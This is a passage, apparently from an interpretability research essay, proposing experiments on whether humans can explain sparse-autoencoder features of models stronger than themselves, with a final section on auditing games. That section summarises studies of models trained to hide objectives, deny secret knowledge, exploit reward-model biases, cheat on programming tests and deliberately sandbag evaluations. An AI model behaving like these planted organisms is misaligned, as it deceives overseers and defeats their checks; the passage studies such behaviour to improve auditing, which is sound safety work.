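n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The terms with *p*(1 − *p*) measure how much the shares vary by luck. For 80% and 70%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

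With only 80 latents per group, the chance of noticing the difference drops to about 31%. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 latents per group.

Subtracting a baseline makes the result noisier. If experts can explain 50% of the baseline latents at both strengths, the sum in brackets grows from 0.37 to 0.87, and the test needs about 680 latents in each of four groups. At ten minutes of expert time per latent, that is roughly 450 hours, which is expensive but feasible. One attempt per latent is sensible because, in a pilot study, Colin's team found that testing more features stabilized a model's score more than testing each feature more often did.

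Language models usually label the latents, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software for this. But people could label a sample of a few thousand, which matters here because a language model might understand a concept that people don't.

More latents can't make up for too few networks. Suppose the true share varies among networks of equal strength with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if strength has no effect, the difference between one weaker and one stronger network then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Comparing the averages of five networks at each strength reduces this to about 3 points.

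A random sample can also miss unfamiliar concepts if they are rare. If they make up 1% of latents, a sample of 290 contains about three. Researchers could therefore take an extra sample from whatever a strong model doesn't share with weaker ones. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to do this. It tested models trained to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. It subtracted the part of each activation that a dictionary based on other models could rebuild, and trained an SAE on the rest. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking compared texts that showed the objective with texts that didn't, which required knowing the objective in advance.

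### Game networks of increasing strength

Researchers could run a test in chess, where ratings put networks and people on the same scale. They could take networks ranging from beginner level to well above the best grandmasters, who are rated around 2800. They would train an SAE on each network with the same positions and settings, and have strong players explain random latents. The networks should be rated without search, since the SAEs don't cover it. Leela's newer networks reach grandmaster level without search, so a test far beyond human level may need stronger networks or another game.

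The measure is the share of latents explained, minus the baseline. If the expectation is right, this difference should hold steady up to about 2800 and then fall. If it is wrong, the trend should not change at 2800.

Network size is the main confounder. Stronger networks are usually larger and may have more features, so a dictionary of the same size covers a smaller share of them. Researchers can hold size constant by comparing versions of a single network saved at different stages of training, as McGrath's team did with AlphaZero. They can also compare a small network trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly to the same rating. If the larger one is harder to explain, size has an effect separate from strength.

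After studying more positions, players should also get a second attempt at the latents they failed to explain. If they can then explain most of these latents, the concepts were unfamiliar but learnable.

Researchers have carried out parts of this design. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* tested chess and Othello SAEs, and Lin and colleagues collected ratings from players. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes SAEs for Leela designed to find what distinguishes good lines of play from bad ones. A full test would still need a series of networks and stronger raters.

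### Two subjects in one model

An experiment could compare a subject in which a language model beats experts with one in which the same model doesn't. Using a single model avoids most differences in size, architecture and SAE training.

One experiment would use a model that is better than biologists at predicting what a protein does but worse than lawyers at reviewing contracts. Researchers would run it on problems from both subjects and list the latents that contributed to its answers. Biologists would then try to explain a random sample of the protein latents, lawyers would do the same for the contract latents, and researchers would compare the shares explained. If the expectation is right, the biologists will explain a smaller share. Its opponents predict no difference after adjusting for differences between the subjects.

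That allowance is the difficult part, because a protein sequence is harder to read than a contract at any level of skill. Running the same test on a weaker model, one below the experts in both subjects, would help:

| Model | Contracts explained | Proteins explained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, ahead of experts on proteins | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Weak model, behind experts on both | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

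In this invented example, at most 5 of the 20 points come from the model being ahead of the biologists.

Researchers could also stay within one subject and compare problems that both the model and the experts solve with problems that only the model solves. If the expectation is right, the latents the model uses to solve the second group will be harder to explain. The problems in the two groups should be similar in length, and their latents should fire about equally often, since rare latents may be harder to explain for other reasons.

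None of the SAE work described so far closely matches this design. Studies of protein models and of language models each cover one side of the comparison, but they use different models and tests.

### Readers weaker than the model

Researchers can study the gap between a reader and a stronger system while somebody still knows the right answer. For example, a chess novice can try to explain a grandmaster's concept, and a grandmaster can mark the explanation. This wouldn't work for a concept that no person has, because nobody could mark the explanation.

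One experiment would ask novices, club players and masters to explain the same latents from the same game-playing network. Older and newer language models could do the same for latents from a current model. Researchers would measure how the pass rate of the explanations changes with the gap between the reader's strength and the system's. If readers fail because they lack the needed concepts, the pass rate should keep falling as the gap widens. If it levels off when weaker readers get more time and can run experiments, the outlook for people reading stronger models is better.

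The main confounder is that weaker readers write less clear descriptions of any network. Every reader should therefore also explain a weak network, to show how much of the loss comes from the gap in ability between reader and network.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried part of this design in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it, and had a smaller model guess the secret. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, can't decode Base64, but information from SAEs still improved its guesses. As a control, the team gave the smaller model the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This mostly didn't help, though it helped a little with Base64, which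 the original model could partly decode.

So a reader can learn something from a model's internals even when it can't follow the input. But the hidden instructions were ordinary ones, such as to reply in Polish, so the reader lacked a skill rather than a concept. The experiments also used only one size of reader for each secret, so they don't show how accuracy changes with the gap between reader and model.

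A good test should vary who uses an explanation as well as who writes it, because weak and strong readers can react differently to the same explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak readers predict what the models would do but misled strong readers, who did better without them. The explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

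### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a property in a model, and another team that doesn't know the property tries to find it. Researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing the second team's success with and without it.

Marks and colleagues introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model exploited biases in the systems that score models, and agents with an NLA later investigated the same model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the model's hidden goal.

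People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and many agents that pooled their findings solved it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the results may be too favourable.

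Sheshadri's team built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. SAEs helped little overall. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having another model write many passages for the investigated model to continue.

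SAEs did help in some cases. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, an SAE raised the auditing agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE had latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. An audit can therefore fail because of the auditor rather than the SAE.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) made the game harder by adding innocent models with decoy habits. The auditors had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They classified only one of five correctly, and two of five when allowed to train the models. Probes for deception worked on one guilty model but also reacted to decoys such as double negatives. The auditors tried SAEs only after they knew the answers, so the game doesn't show whether SAEs would have changed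 the result.

The main confounder is how researchers plant the property. In the *AuditBench* models, tools that read or change a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for one training method, but the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points when models had stricter training against confessing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on how researchers train them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that among models with a planted gender bias, the J-lens showed less of the bias in those that kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Cywiński's team found that its first models made interpretability look too good because their training data contained almost nothing except the secret. Mixing in unrelated conversations removed much of interpretability's advantage.

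Planted properties may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen's team points out that planted properties often show up as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word that is active for no visible reason. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, and tools rarely reveal the connection. The NLA's output described the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit to the prompt changed a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the problem by including tasks that don't depend on a planted goal, such as working out whether a hint misled the model.

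A test of the expectation also needs planted properties that differ in how familiar they are. One model might change its behaviour when a text mentions the sea. Another might do so when a weighted sum of 500 word frequencies, with randomly chosen weights, passes a threshold. Auditors would try to predict which new texts trigger the change, and researchers would measure how much an SAE improves their success in each case. If the expectation is right, the SAE will help with the sea but not with the sum. Opponents of the expectation predict that it will help with both.

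Random weights are a harsh test, because a concept a model learns from the world probably has more structure. The model might also learn the rule without storing it as one feature. Researchers can check this with a probe, since they know the rule and can produce as many labelled examples as they need.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The share of explained latents could fall because the SAE works less well or because people lack the concepts to explain what it finds. To distinguish these causes, researchers should also compare each SAE with a probe on concepts people already know, such as an attacked queen. If the SAE does as well on these as before while more of its other latents go unexplained, missing human concepts are the more likely cause.

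| Experiment | Decline from alien concepts | Decline from SAE limits | No decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game networks | The share explained falls only beyond human strength, and known concepts stay easy to find | The share falls with size at any strength, and known concepts get lost too | The share stays level or rises |
| Two subjects in one model | The share is lower where the model beats experts | The share is lower for rare features in both subjects | The shares are equal after allowing for the subject |
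| Weaker readers | The pass rate keeps falling as the gap widens | Even the strongest readers fail | The pass rate levels off with more time and experiments |
| Auditing games | The SAE helps only with familiar properties | The SAE misses even familiar properties that a probe can find | The SAE helps with both kinds |

If both kinds of decline occur together, researchers could train a larger SAE on the same network and repeat the test. Latents that blended several ordinary features should then split into parts that experts can explain, while a latent for a single unfamiliar concept should remain unexplained.
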